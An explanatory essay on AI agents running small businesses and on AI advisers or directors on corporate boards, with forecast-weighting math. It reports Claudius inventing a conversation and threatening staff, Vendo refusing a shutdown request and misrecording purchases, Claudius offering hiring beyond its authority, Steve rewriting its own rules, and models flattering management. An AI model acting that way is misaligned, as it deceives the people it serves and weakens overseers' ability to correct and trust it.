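Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm in the same month, with an agent called Mona that ran on Google's Gemini. Mona had about $21,000. It arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and hired baristas, who made the coffee and took instructions over Slack. The café also passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities.

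Mona was much worse at routine ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it missed the ordering deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, then suggested using a high-speed oven, but the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame" (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

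Andon Labs suspected that the cause was Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When an old order dropped out of it, Mona no longer had a record of the purchase in view. An ordinary stock-control program would prevent many of these errors, so they are weak evidence about whether a better-equipped AI could run a company. The mistake with the eggs was different, because to avoid it Mona only needed to consider what equipment the café had.

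*Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, some of it on setting up. Sales averaged around $200 a day. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that in November the café was still unprofitable and made fewer than ten sales on most days. Ten customers a day would have to spend $20 each to match the early sales, so trade has probably fallen sharply since the novelty wore off.

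On many days Mona's token costs equalled or exceeded the café's revenue. This is weak evidence against AI managers, because a café with fewer than ten purchases a day could not pay a human manager either. At a large company, the AI would cost little to run compared with the cost of its mistakes.

### Skyfall's three software businesses

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, bought existing businesses for its AI to run. In July 2026 it planned to spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business and double its revenue within six months. On 9 November it launched Steve-001, a network of agents that by then ran three small digital businesses. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another was 3% below its level at purchase. The third had joined only a week earlier.

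Skyfall AI calls Steve "the world's first AI CEO", but a human owner sets the goals and makes the business-critical decisions. Steve proposes an action, and a separate set of rules checks its type, cost and effect on customers. The rules then allow the action, allow it and notify the owner, hold it for approval, or block it. For instance, an owner might allow refunds of up to $30 and require approval for larger ones. *Beyond the Next Word*, a page by the investor NextView, adds that people were to sign the legal paperwork, set up the initial systems and file the taxes.

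This is a sensible way to delegate. Steve's proposals can also include a forecast, a time frame and a level of confidence, which it later compares with the result. A board could use this record to judge how far to trust it. But Steve also rewrites its own code and instructions. After two agents kept passing a website update back and forth, it changed its rules so that a coordinating agent would settle such disputes. A good record from September may therefore not reflect the system making decisions in November.

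The revenue figures come from Skyfall, which developed Steve and wants other founders to put their businesses on it. Skyfall withholds the businesses' names, so outsiders cannot check the results with customers. It also gives no starting figure, so growth of 127.7% could mean a rise from $1,000 a month to $2,277. Higher revenue may not mean higher profit, since a company can often raise revenue by spending more on advertising. Skyfall measured the growth over "the last quarter" but had run the business on Steve for only a little over two months, so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over.

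There is no control group of similar businesses that people ran over the same period, which makes the second business's results hard to interpret. Skyfall says that the business's revenue has stabilised after five years of decline. But a business shrinking by 15% a year would also be about 3% smaller after a little over two months. Steve may have stopped the decline, or it may have continued.

Skyfall plans to spend $2 million on five more start-ups, which it could use for a better test. It could pick at random which ones Steve takes over first, and leave the others with human managers for six months on the same budget. Five businesses would be too few for a firm conclusion, but the comparison would be much more informative than the present figures.

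### From a small business to a major company

Petersson guessed in June that AI could take over a vending business immediately, a company like Walmart in perhaps two years, and healthcare in perhaps five. *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company* (Gil, 2026) reports that Skyfall's Sam Pasupalak hopes to automate businesses worth tens of millions of dollars as early as next year. These are guesses by people who develop such systems, and the evidence behind them comes from businesses whose owners could easily absorb the loss if everything went wrong.

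Some of the failures would matter less at a large company, which has purchasing limits, stock records and lawyers, and whose managers would have questioned 3,000 gloves. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is also far less capable than the best current models. But a chief executive has to deal with many things at once, and Andon Labs' agents have struggled with that. When about 25 Fortune journalists tried an agent called Vendo, it lost track of orders, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and rushed to order everything the night before the event. Petersson admitted that a hundred simultaneous requests could overwhelm it. Splitting the work among specialised agents might help, although Skyfall's deadlock shows that those agents can fail to coordinate.

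Feedback is also much slower at the top of a large company. A vending business that sells 100 items a week gets more than 5,000 results a year, most of them within days. Samruk-Kazyna's board considered 79 matters in 2025, and the results of an acquisition or a new factory may take years to appear. Claudius failed to learn from its discounts even with fast feedback. Much of the later improvement came from people who studied its mistakes and changed its tools and procedures. A major company could employ such people too, but they would have far fewer results to learn from.

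Negotiation would be harder because more money would be at stake. If an AI that bought $10 billion of supplies a year paid 1% more to be agreeable, it would cost the company $100 million a year. Suppliers could also practise against the same model, trying thousands of arguments until one made it concede, which they couldn't do with a human chief executive. Vendo rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior Fortune staff, so agents can resist some deception, but a supplier with millions to gain would try harder than a journalist.

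Regulators and staff would also be less forgiving. Claudius once offered a colleague $10 an hour to guard the fridge, though it had no authority to hire and the wage was below California's minimum. This was funny in an office experiment, but a similar mistake in the pay policy of a company with 100,000 employees could lead to lawsuits and strikes. Mona's permits and successful inspection suggest that an agent can meet clear legal requirements, but they are weak evidence that it could persuade a competition authority to approve a merger. Andon Labs also protected the employees in these experiments, so people whose jobs really depend on an AI boss may not be as tolerant of one.

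None of these businesses has been through a crisis on the scale of a product recall or a major fraud. The closest thing to one began on the afternoon of 31 March 2025, when Claudius invented a conversation with a non-existent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another company to restock the fridge. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It recovered later that day, and Anthropic never worked out exactly what triggered the episode. A chief executive in that state could cancel a vital contract before the board could meet.

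The board would then need to remove the AI quickly. A Fortune journalist asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, and it refused. That was arguably the right response to a customer, since otherwise anyone could close the business with a message. But it doesn't show whether Vendo would have obeyed its owner. A board should test whether an AI will do so before appointing it chief executive, and again after every upgrade.

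## Would an AI bring a different viewpoint to a board?

An AI can improve a board's decisions without having better judgement than the directors, as long as it makes different mistakes from theirs. It is uncertain whether it would. Language models learn from far more text than any director could read, and they have no career to protect. But different models often make the same mistakes, and they tend to agree with whoever is asking. Management may also have used the same model to write the proposal the board is considering.

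### How a bad estimate can help

Differing views can help a group in two ways. People who approach a problem differently look for solutions in different places, so one can improve on a plan that another thought was finished. And when a group averages its members' estimates of a quantity, such as next year's sales, errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

Scott Page, who studies complex systems at the University of Michigan, gives an exact formula for the second effect in *Making the Difference* (2007). If θ is the true value, the *s*ᵢ are the individual estimates and *c* is their average, then

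(*c* − θ)² = average of (*s*ᵢ − θ)² − average of (*s*ᵢ − *c*)².

The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the estimates, which measures how much they differ. This is true of any set of numbers. Each person's error is the gap between their estimate and the average, plus the gap between the average and the truth. When these sums are squared and averaged, the cross terms cancel because deviations from an average add up to zero.

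Take an invented case in which three directors value a takeover target that is really worth $100 million. All three are too high, so averaging their estimates does little good. Then an AI joins them:

| Estimates ($ million) | Average individual squared error | Variance | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110, 115, 120 | 241.7 | 16.7 | 225.0 |
| 110, 115, 120 and an AI's 80 | 281.3 | 242.2 | 39.1 |
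| 110, 115, 120 and an AI's 120 | 281.3 | 17.2 | 264.1 |

In both cases, the AI's estimate is off by $20 million, as much as the worst director's. An estimate of $80 million still cuts the group's squared error from 225 to about 39, because it is too low and partly offsets the directors' overestimate. An estimate of $120 million increases the group's error because it is also too high.

Page applied the formula to seven experts' predictions of the first 12 picks in the 2005 draft of American football players. The experts' average squared error was 137.3 and the variance of their predictions was 102.9, so the group's squared error was 34.4. The best expert's squared error was 75. By this measure, a group never does worse than its average member, but it only sometimes does better than its best member.

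The board would not know the true value when it decided. If the target were really worth $120 million, the AI's $80 million estimate would raise the group's squared error from 25 to 189. Page's remark that diversity matters "just as much" as individual ability is correct as arithmetic, but a member who adds variance usually adds individual error too. If the target is worth $100 million and an AI values it at $200 million, the variance rises from about 17 to 1,367, and the group's squared error rises to 1,314. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) also criticises Page's use of this formula.

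Boards usually vote instead of averaging their estimates, which loses part of the benefit of an AI's different view. At a price of $108 million, all three directors would think the target a bargain and outvote the AI three to one. But the average of the four estimates is $106.25 million, which is below the price and therefore a reason to refuse. A board that wants to benefit from an AI's different view should collect everyone's estimates before it votes, whether or not the AI has a vote.

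### Does diversity beat ability?

Page and the economist Lu Hong made a bolder claim about problem-solving in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their theorem has four conditions:

1. The problem is hard enough that no single solver always finds the best answer.
2. All the solvers are reasonably competent.
3. For any answer short of the best, at least one solver can find an improvement.
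4. The teams are fairly large and come from a large pool.

Under these conditions, a randomly chosen team almost always beats a team of the best individuals. Page argues this happens because the best individuals tend to think alike, so they get stuck in the same places.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that the theorem is false as stated and trivial once corrected. Its conditions imply that all the solvers working together always find the best answer, while the best solver alone sometimes fails. The proof then relies on copies of the solvers. If there are six distinct solvers, each roll of a die can pick a copy of one of them. Fifty rolls produce the random team, which very probably includes all six. The team of top performers is the best fifty from 10,000 rolls, who are very probably all copies of the same solver. Six different solvers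 would be expected to beat one solver copied fifty times, and employers do not choose between job applicants in this way.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten randomly chosen search programs beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced the result but found that teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the median random team, and concluded that the benefit came from randomness. This is a good objection to Hong and Page's measure of diversity, though a better measure might have given a different result. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which also re-examines the models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models cannot reliably show when.

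So the theorem gives a board no good reason to choose a mediocre AI just because it is unusual. However, the assumption about copies is much more realistic for AI than for people, since a company could fill five seats with the same model. Thompson's criticism shows why the company would gain little over filling one seat. The five copies would have five votes, but they would get stuck in much the same places.

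### Diverse boards in practice

Most research on board diversity is about gender and ethnicity (*A Diverse View on Board Diversity*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). The average link between women on boards and company performance is close to zero. *Does Gender Matter?* (Pletzer, Nikolova and colleagues, 2015) combined 20 studies of 3,097 companies and found a correlation of 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.07. It also cites a larger meta-analysis by Post and Byron, which found correlations of 0.047 with accounting returns and 0.014 with market performance. *Female Leadership and Financial Performance* (Gomoryova, 2024) collected 1,131 estimates from 96 studies of women in senior positions and found a negligible effect after correcting for journals' mild preference for positive results.

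Quota laws offer a better test because they force companies to appoint more women, however well the companies are doing. *The Effects of Board Gender Quotas* (De Acutis, Weber and Wurm, 2024) reviewed 51 studies of such laws. Nearly 40% of the estimates for firm performance were significantly positive, and fewer were significantly negative. For stock market responses, 43% of the estimates were significantly negative and 16% significantly positive. Investors may have been too pessimistic, or the performance measures, which include environmental and social scores, may reflect things investors don't value.

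An average near zero can hide effects that differ between companies. *Women in the Boardroom and Their Impact on Governance and Performance* (Adams and Ferreira, 2008) covers 1,939 US companies between 1996 and 2003. Women missed fewer meetings than men, and men's attendance was better on boards with more women. Chief executives were also more likely to leave after a large fall in the share price (one standard deviation) if the board had more women. The chance of leaving rose by about 10 percentage points on a board with no women and about 15 on one that was 40% female.

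Companies with more women on the board also performed better, but this link reversed once Adams and Ferreira accounted for lasting differences between companies and the possibility that successful companies attract more women. Having more women on the board helped companies with weak shareholder rights and harmed those with strong ones, perhaps because companies with strong shareholder rights already had enough supervision. *Board gender diversity and firm performance* (Wu, 2025) also found a negative average effect across 40 countries. But the negative effect was weaker in countries with better government and less corruption, which does not fit easily with the idea that women directors help most where governance is poor.

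Demographic diversity is only a rough guide to cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people think. But more direct measures of cognitive diversity do not show large effects either. *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024) combined 615 reports on teams of many kinds. Demographic diversity, job-related diversity (such as experience in different departments) and cognitive diversity (such as personality and education) all correlated positively with performance on average. Each correlation was below 0.1, so each type of diversity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in performance. The correlations were stronger for complex or creative tasks, which is encouraging for boards.

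Individual studies of cognitive diversity have had conflicting results. Wallrich and colleagues cite an experiment in which student teams with more varied cognitive abilities did better at running real start-ups. But Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren found in *Director skill sets* that companies performed better when their directors' skills overlapped more. Directors may need some shared knowledge to understand each other's warnings.

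This research is a rough guide to what an AI would do. SKAI's appearance as a young woman on a board of men adds nothing to the range of views. Diversity may also cause fewer problems with an AI, because many of them come from people siding with others like themselves. Vlerick Business School's *Diverse boards with misaligned skills hurt business performance* describes boards that split into subgroups and then failed to use their minority directors' perspectives. Shared experience with the chief executive made this less likely. An AI has no subgroup to side with, but it has no shared experience with anyone either, so directors may find it easy to ignore.

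### An AI as the dissenter

Groupthink is the tendency of a close group to agree too early because nobody wants to cause conflict. A director who opposes a popular chief executive risks friendships and perhaps future board seats. Angie Low, who researches corporate governance in Singapore, argues in Nanyang Business School's *What if AI sits on the board of directors?* (2026) that an AI is free of this pressure and could test management's assumptions, point out inconsistencies and act as an "internal activist".

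Pugh (2019), in *Why Not Appoint an Algorithm to Your Corporate Board?*, makes a similar case with the example of Tesla, whose directors had struggled to restrain Elon Musk. Pugh thinks other directors would find it harder to disregard an AI's vote than its advice, because they would need good reasons to oppose it. But the chair could get the same result without giving the AI a vote, by requiring a written reply to each of its objections. And if the AI were always in a minority of one, directors might soon get used to outvoting it.

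Page compares AI with consultants, who don't have to be cleverer than a company's managers to be worth their fee, because they can help by being moderately capable and thinking differently. However, some companies, Page notes, hire consultants to add credibility to decisions they have already made, and an AI could serve the same purpose for much less money.

Some directors already use AI as a devil's advocate, which argues against a proposal regardless of its merits. *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited* explains that researchers distinguish disagreements about the task from personal conflict to separate useful disputes from harmful ones. An AI could offer disagreement about the task with less personal conflict. But if it argues against all forty acquisitions that a board considers, its opposition does not help the board tell the good ones from the bad. The directors must then rely on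 their own judgement of its arguments, and a fluent case against a good deal could persuade them to reject it. It would be better to ask the AI for its own estimate of a deal first and for the opposing case afterwards.

Constant dissent may also discourage managers from taking bold risks. Low argues that managers take such risks more readily if they trust the board to be understanding when a reasonable risk fails, and doubts that they would trust an AI in this way. Together with Adams and Ferreira's findings, this suggests that an AI critic would be most useful where the board rarely challenges management, and could make a well-supervised company too cautious. But a chief executive whom the board rarely challenges is also well placed to choose an AI that agrees with them.

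### Language models share mistakes

Two judges have correlated errors if they tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this for more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

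Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who misunderstand a question may also make the same mistake, and the study had no human group for comparison. In the four-option dataset, sharing a developer raised how often two models chose the same wrong answer, when both were wrong, by only about 2 percentage points, but accuracy mattered much more. The study's regression implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. For two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be about 74%. A board that chose the best model from each of two developers would probably get less variety than it expected.

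Company names can also be a poor guide to whether two models will answer differently. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably weak, so not all of these rejections were mistakes. But the result shows that companies that pick their AI separately can still reject the same people, and perhaps the same investments.

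The study leaves open whether directors' mistakes are shared by language models. The models learn from text that people wrote, including the management books and business news that directors read, so some overlap is likely. Kim and colleagues also cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to creative tasks were much more similar to each other than people's answers were. If the same is true of business judgement, a second AI on a board might add very little, even if the first added a new view.

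### Flattery

An AI can have a different view and still not express it. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like answers that agree with them. Claudius, the AI that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, let customers talk it into discounts. An AI on a board could similarly find merit in whatever the chair seems to favour.

An AI that flattered management would remove most of the benefit in the takeover example. If its own analysis gave $80 million, but it answered $110 million after reading management's enthusiastic paper, the group's squared error would be 189 instead of 39.

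INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*, which draws on conversations with more than 50 senior directors in 2024, warns that AI often avoids contentious debates. It also describes two chairs who asked an AI to review their boards' conclusions. A Finnish chair found that ChatGPT's recommendations matched the board's, which made the directors more confident. A chair in the Netherlands asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to re-examine four conclusions. Claude confirmed three, and the board debated the fourth again.

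The Finnish board's confidence was justified only if ChatGPT would have disagreed with a bad strategy. Suppose a board is right 70% of the time. If an AI endorses 80% of the board's correct conclusions and 40% of its wrong ones, an endorsement raises the probability that the conclusion is correct from 70% to 82%. If a more flattering AI endorses 95% of the correct conclusions and 90% of the wrong ones, its endorsement raises the probability to only 71%. Directors who see only the endorsement cannot tell which of these AIs they are using.

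These anecdotes do not show how common flattery is in boardrooms, but a company could easily test its own system. It could give the AI the papers for fifty past proposals twice, first with a note saying the chair supports the proposal, then with one saying the chair opposes it. If the recommendation changed in fifteen cases, the AI would be following the chair on at least 30% of proposals. Even if the system passed, directors would be wise to ask for its opinion before sharing their own.

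### When everyone asks the same AI

Even if an AI has no seat on the board, directors and managers may all consult the same model. INSEAD Knowledge advises directors to start by using the same model for a few meetings and comparing notes. Low recommends that companies provide one secure AI for the whole board, partly to stop directors from putting confidential papers into public chatbots. Both suggestions are sensible for training and security, but they make the directors' views less independent.

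If the three directors in the earlier example each privately consult an AI that values the target at $120 million, and each moves halfway towards that figure, their estimates become $115 million, $117.5 million and $120 million. The variance falls from 16.7 to 4.2, so they arrive at the meeting closer to agreement, but the squared error of their average rises from 225 to 306. An AI valuation of $80 million would have made their average much more accurate, so sharing an AI is not always harmful. In either case, the AI has half the influence on the result before the meeting begins.

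Mark Freebairn of Odgers warned Birchall that AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors lean too heavily on a tool that few of them understand. Low expects that if a director opposed the chief executive and the AI sided with management, the other directors might increasingly trust the AI, which would leave the dissenting director worse off than before AI arrived.

The problem is more serious when management uses the same model. If executives have already used it to test and revise a proposal, it will find few weaknesses when the directors ask it to look, and most of those that remain will be ones it cannot detect. The directors may take the lack of criticism as a sign that the proposal is strong. The board could use a different model from management's, ideally without revealing which, although the evidence on shared errors suggests that this would help only partly.

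### One AI or several?

A board could appoint one AI or a panel of AIs from different developers. Because the best models share so many errors, extra AIs may mainly give AI more influence. If three AI directors joined the three people and all valued the target at $120 million, they would hold half the seats and raise the group's squared error to 306, as the shared adviser did. It would be safer to count the panel's combined judgement once and show the directors where its members disagreed. The disagreements may be more useful than the average, because they show which questions need more work.

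The members of such a panel should be competent, but the most accurate models are not always the best choice. An AI that valued the target at $112 million would be closer to the truth than one that valued it at $80 million, yet it would reduce the group's squared error only to 203, while the less accurate AI would reduce it to 39. The company could use its own old forecasts to look for models whose past mistakes differed from its directors' and from each other's. It would need many forecasts, because a single useful disagreement could be luck.

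Using one AI to grade the others would not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that when a model judged others' answers, it overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models because it failed to recognise correct answers to questions it had got wrong. The results of an AI's past decisions are a better guide to its judgement.

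A cheaper option is to give one model several roles, such as a sceptical finance director, a competitor and a regulator. This could work well for finding objections, because each role directs the model's attention to different problems. It is less promising for estimates, because every role draws on the same knowledge. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model wrote less varied computer code than the code it had learned from, and changing the prompts did not fix this. Claudius's AI boss was not an independent check either, despite its strict instructions.

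Giving the AIs different information may help more than giving them different personalities. INSEAD Knowledge describes a company whose board approved a safety plan based on surveys that covered employees but not contractors. Accidents fell among employees but rose at the contractors' sites. An AI with access to the contractors' accident reports could have warned the board, but ten AIs from different developers might all have approved the plan if they had seen only the surveys.

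## How should a chief executive weigh an AI's judgement against that of experienced directors?

When an AI and the directors disagree about what will happen, the chief executive should weight their forecasts by how accurate each is and how much their errors overlap. Few companies have enough past results to do this precisely, so a sensible start is to give equal weight to the AI's forecast and the average of the directors' forecasts. People rarely combine advice this way unaided, because they rely on AI too much in some situations and too little in others, so the chief executive needs a fixed procedure. The AI's accuracy is not a reason to give its judgement any weight on what the company should aim for.

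### Predictions and aims

A chief executive deciding whether to close an old factory needs to predict how much the closure would save and whether customers would put up with slower deliveries. The outcomes eventually become known, so the chief executive can check who has been right about such things before. The chief executive also has to decide how large a saving would justify dismissing 800 people. That is a question about aims, and no later event could show that the right answer was $40 million a year and not $20 million, so nobody can build up a record of getting it right.

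People who disagree about a decision often don't notice whether they disagree about its likely effects or about what the company should aim for. If an AI expects a closure to save $30 million and a director expects $10 million, the accuracy of their past savings forecasts is relevant. If both expect $30 million but the director thinks this too little to justify the job losses, neither's forecasting record is relevant. Directors have a say on aims because shareholders elected them to make such decisions, not because their past judgements proved correct.

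A company's attitude to risk should be treated in the same way as its aims. An investment might have a 60% chance of gaining $200 million and a 40% chance of losing $150 million. On average it gains $60 million, but a board could accept these figures and still refuse, because a $150 million loss would leave the company dependent on its lenders' goodwill. An AI that simply recommends investing has assumed an attitude to risk, probably without stating it. The chief executive should therefore ask the AI for the probabilities and amounts before a recommendation.

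Directors' judgement about aims also improves somewhat with practice, but much of that improvement is in prediction. A director who objects that closing the factory "isn't who we are" may mean that skilled staff at other sites will start to leave, which the company can test. It is worth turning as much of the disagreement as possible into such predictions and leaving the rest to the directors. The AI can still help with the rest, for instance by pointing out that the board spent more last year to save fewer jobs. The directors then have to decide which of the two decisions was wrong.

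### Combining numerical estimates

Suppose an AI and a director each estimate what a takeover target is worth, and the chief executive takes a weighted average. Let *a* be the typical size of the AI's errors (their standard deviation), *h* the typical size of the human's, and *r* the correlation between them. If the AI gets weight *w* and the human gets 1 − *w*, the average squared error of the combination is

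*w*²*a*² + (1 − *w*)²*h*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rah*.

This is smallest when

*w* = (*h*² − *rah*) / (*a*² + *h*² − 2*rah*).

Yee (2007), in *A Bayesian Framework For Combining Valuation Estimates*, gives an equivalent formula and traces it to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. The table shows the result when the AI is typically wrong by $8 million and the director by $10 million:

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the AI | Error with the best weight ($ million) | Error with equal weights ($ million) |
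|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 8.0 | 8.5 |

The director is less accurate than the AI but still deserves 39% of the weight if their errors are unrelated, and the combination is more accurate than either alone. At a correlation of 0.8, the director deserves no weight, because the director's estimates, though still decent, contain no useful information that the AI's lack. This happens whenever the correlation equals the ratio of the AI's typical error to the director's (*r* = *a*/*h*). Shared errors therefore shift weight towards the more accurate judge, and an AI and a director probably share some.

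When *r* is above 0.8, the formula gives the director a negative weight, so the chief executive would have to start from the AI's figure and move away from the director's. That is hard to defend in a boardroom. It is also unwise, because a small error in estimating *r* could be enough to make the weight negative, so zero is a sensible minimum.

The formula assumes that both judges are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero. Yee makes the same assumption and leaves the analyst to remove any bias first. If the AI's valuations were on average $6 million too high, a weight of 0.61 would make the combined estimate about $3.7 million too high. The formula also assumes that the chief executive knows the sizes of the errors and their correlation, that these stay the same, and that an overestimate does as much harm as an equal underestimate.

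A chief executive should also compare the AI with the board's average estimate, which can be more accurate than any single director's. If ten directors each have a typical error of $10 million, and the correlation between any two directors' errors is 0.5, their average has a typical error of $7.4 million. The AI, with a typical error of $8 million, is more accurate than each director but less accurate than their average. If its errors were unrelated to theirs, the best combined estimate would give the AI a weight of 0.46 and the board's average 0.54. So a supplier's claim that its system "beats experienced directors" could be true even if the system should get less than half the weight.

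### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters have had a formula for weighting forecasts for more than 50 years, but a simple average often does better in practice. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of this research, calls this the "forecast combination puzzle". It cites a large forecasting competition in which an equal-weight combination came third for yearly data, and a study of economic forecasts in which few elaborate methods beat the simple average.

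The main reason is that forecasters have to estimate the weights from past errors and rarely have enough of them. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, perfect weights reduce the error only from $7.8 million to $7.6 million, so imperfect weights can easily lose the whole advantage. If the company estimated the weight from 20 past valuations, its estimate would typically fall between about 0.3 and 1.1, when the correct weight is 0.71. On average, it would need about 17 past valuations with known results before its estimated weights did better than equal ones. A company that buys three businesses a year would take almost six years to collect that many, and by then it would probably have replaced the AI several times.

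Bates and Granger suggested ignoring the correlation and weighting each forecaster by the inverse of their past squared error. In the example, this gives the AI a weight of 0.61. Wang and colleagues report that later tests supported this shortcut, because correlations are hard to estimate. Yee describes another compromise, which starts with equal weights and moves them part of the way towards the estimated ones.

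Equal weights work poorly when one judge is much better than the other. If their errors are unrelated, a simple average beats the better judge alone only while the worse judge's typical error is less than about 1.7 times as large. If the AI's error fell to $4 million and the board's average stayed at $7.4 million, equal weights would give an error of $4.2 million, slightly worse than using the AI's figure alone. The best weights, about 0.77 for the AI and 0.23 for the board, would reduce the error to $3.5 million, so the directors' judgement would still help, but only if the chief executive gave it less weight than the AI's.

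The chief executive should decide how much weight to give the AI's and the directors' estimates before seeing them. American courts used to value shares by combining market price, net assets and past earnings, with weights that the judge chose for each case. Yee cites a small sample in which net assets received 46% of the weight on average, but the figure varied widely. Judges may have had good reasons to vary the weights, but someone who chooses them after seeing valuations of $80 million and $120 million can justify any price in between. A chief executive who wants a deal to go ahead has an obvious reason to choose weights that support it.

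### Yes-or-no decisions

A board often has to approve or reject something, and then there are no estimates to average. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, set out the best rule for this case, which Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. If a judge is right with probability *p*, their vote should have the weight

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, because their judgement is no better than a coin toss. A director who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and an AI that is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so the AI counts for about two such directors, instead of one as it would under the usual rule of one vote per seat.

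The difference matters less than one might expect at first, and then a great deal as the AI improves. The table shows how often a board would be right if it consisted of an AI and ten directors who were each right 60% of the time:

| How often the AI is right | Its weight, in directors | Board is right, one vote each | Board is right, weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.1 | 77.4% | 77.6% |
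| 80% | 3.4 | 79.4% | 83.3% |
| 90% | 5.4 | 81.4% | 90.6% |

An AI worth 2.1 directors can narrowly overturn a six-to-four majority, but in such a close case the board is almost as likely to be right either way. If the AI were right 90% of the time, giving it a single vote would waste most of its accuracy. But the ten directors would add very little to such an AI, since the whole board would be right 90.6% of the time.

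These figures assume that the judges make their mistakes independently, but directors who read the same papers and discuss them do not. If ten directors always voted alike, they would supply one opinion that is right 60% of the time, and an AI that is right 70% of the time should outweigh all of them. Most boards fall somewhere between this case and the table, so an AI whose mistakes are unrelated to the directors' could deserve well over the weight of two directors.

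The basic rule also assumes that approval and rejection are equally likely to be right before anyone votes, and that both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If the board thinks that approving a bad acquisition would do three times as much harm as missing a good one, it should approve a deal only if the deal is at least 75% likely to be good. In the weighted vote, the votes in favour must then exceed those against by at least the equivalent of 2.7 directors. The AI's accuracy determines how much its vote counts, but the directors should decide how large a majority to require, because that depends on how harmful they think each mistake would be.

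The formula is also unreliable when records are short. An AI that got its first five decisions right has an observed accuracy of 100%, so the formula would give it infinite weight. For uncertain records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a less extreme rule that sets each weight to the observed accuracy minus one half. Under that rule, the AI would have as much weight as five directors with 60% accuracy, which is still a lot to base on five decisions.

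Even if every director has one vote, the chief executive can use the weights when forming their own view or show the directors a weighted tally before the official vote.

### What directors know and the AI does not

The formulas suit judges who see much the same evidence but differ in skill, whereas directors often have evidence that the AI lacks. One may have heard that the target's chief engineer is about to leave, or have seen its founder break a promise at another company. Angie Low of Nanyang Business School argues that people keep an advantage in interpreting a company's culture, because relationships within it can change from day to day. This is plausible, although a director who visits seven times a year may not understand the culture well either.

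When a director has a relevant fact that the AI lacks, the chief executive should give the AI the fact and ask again, or make the adjustment by hand if the information is too sensitive to enter. Averaging their estimates is the wrong way to use the fact. Suppose the AI values an acquisition target at $100 million, and a director agrees with its analysis but subtracts $15 million because an engineer is leaving. The average is $92.5 million, but the AI's higher figure isn't evidence against the adjustment, because the AI didn't have the information. The best estimate is $85 million if the engineer is certain to leave, or $91 million if there is a 60% chance of it.

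People seem to be bad at allowing for this. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper about college advisers, cites Balakrishnan and colleagues' finding that people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was valuable and too little when it was not. One would expect this pattern if people gave the algorithm about the same weight every time. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) also cites Balakrishnan and colleagues as finding that decision-makers with private information weigh AI advice "naively".

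A chief executive can't give a director's judgement extra weight just because the director has a feeling about a deal. A useful test is whether the director can name the fact behind the feeling and estimate how much it changes the figure. If not, the feeling may still be useful, but it should count only as part of the director's ordinary estimate, whose accuracy the company can check. Likewise, an AI that has read 40,000 supplier contracts no director has opened should identify the clauses that affect its estimate, so that the directors can adjust theirs.

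### Counting the same advice twice

A director who has already asked the AI brings some of its opinion to the meeting. If the director has moved a share *m* of the way towards the AI's estimate, and the chief executive then gives the AI weight *w*, the AI's actual weight is

*w* + (1 − *w*)*m*.

Suppose a director thinks a target is worth $100 million, sees that the AI puts it at $120 million, and settles on $110 million. The chief executive, intending to give each of them half the weight, averages $110 million and $120 million to get $115 million. This gives the AI three-quarters of the weight, because the director's revised figure already reflects the AI's estimate. Averaging the two original estimates would have given $110 million, as the chief executive intended.

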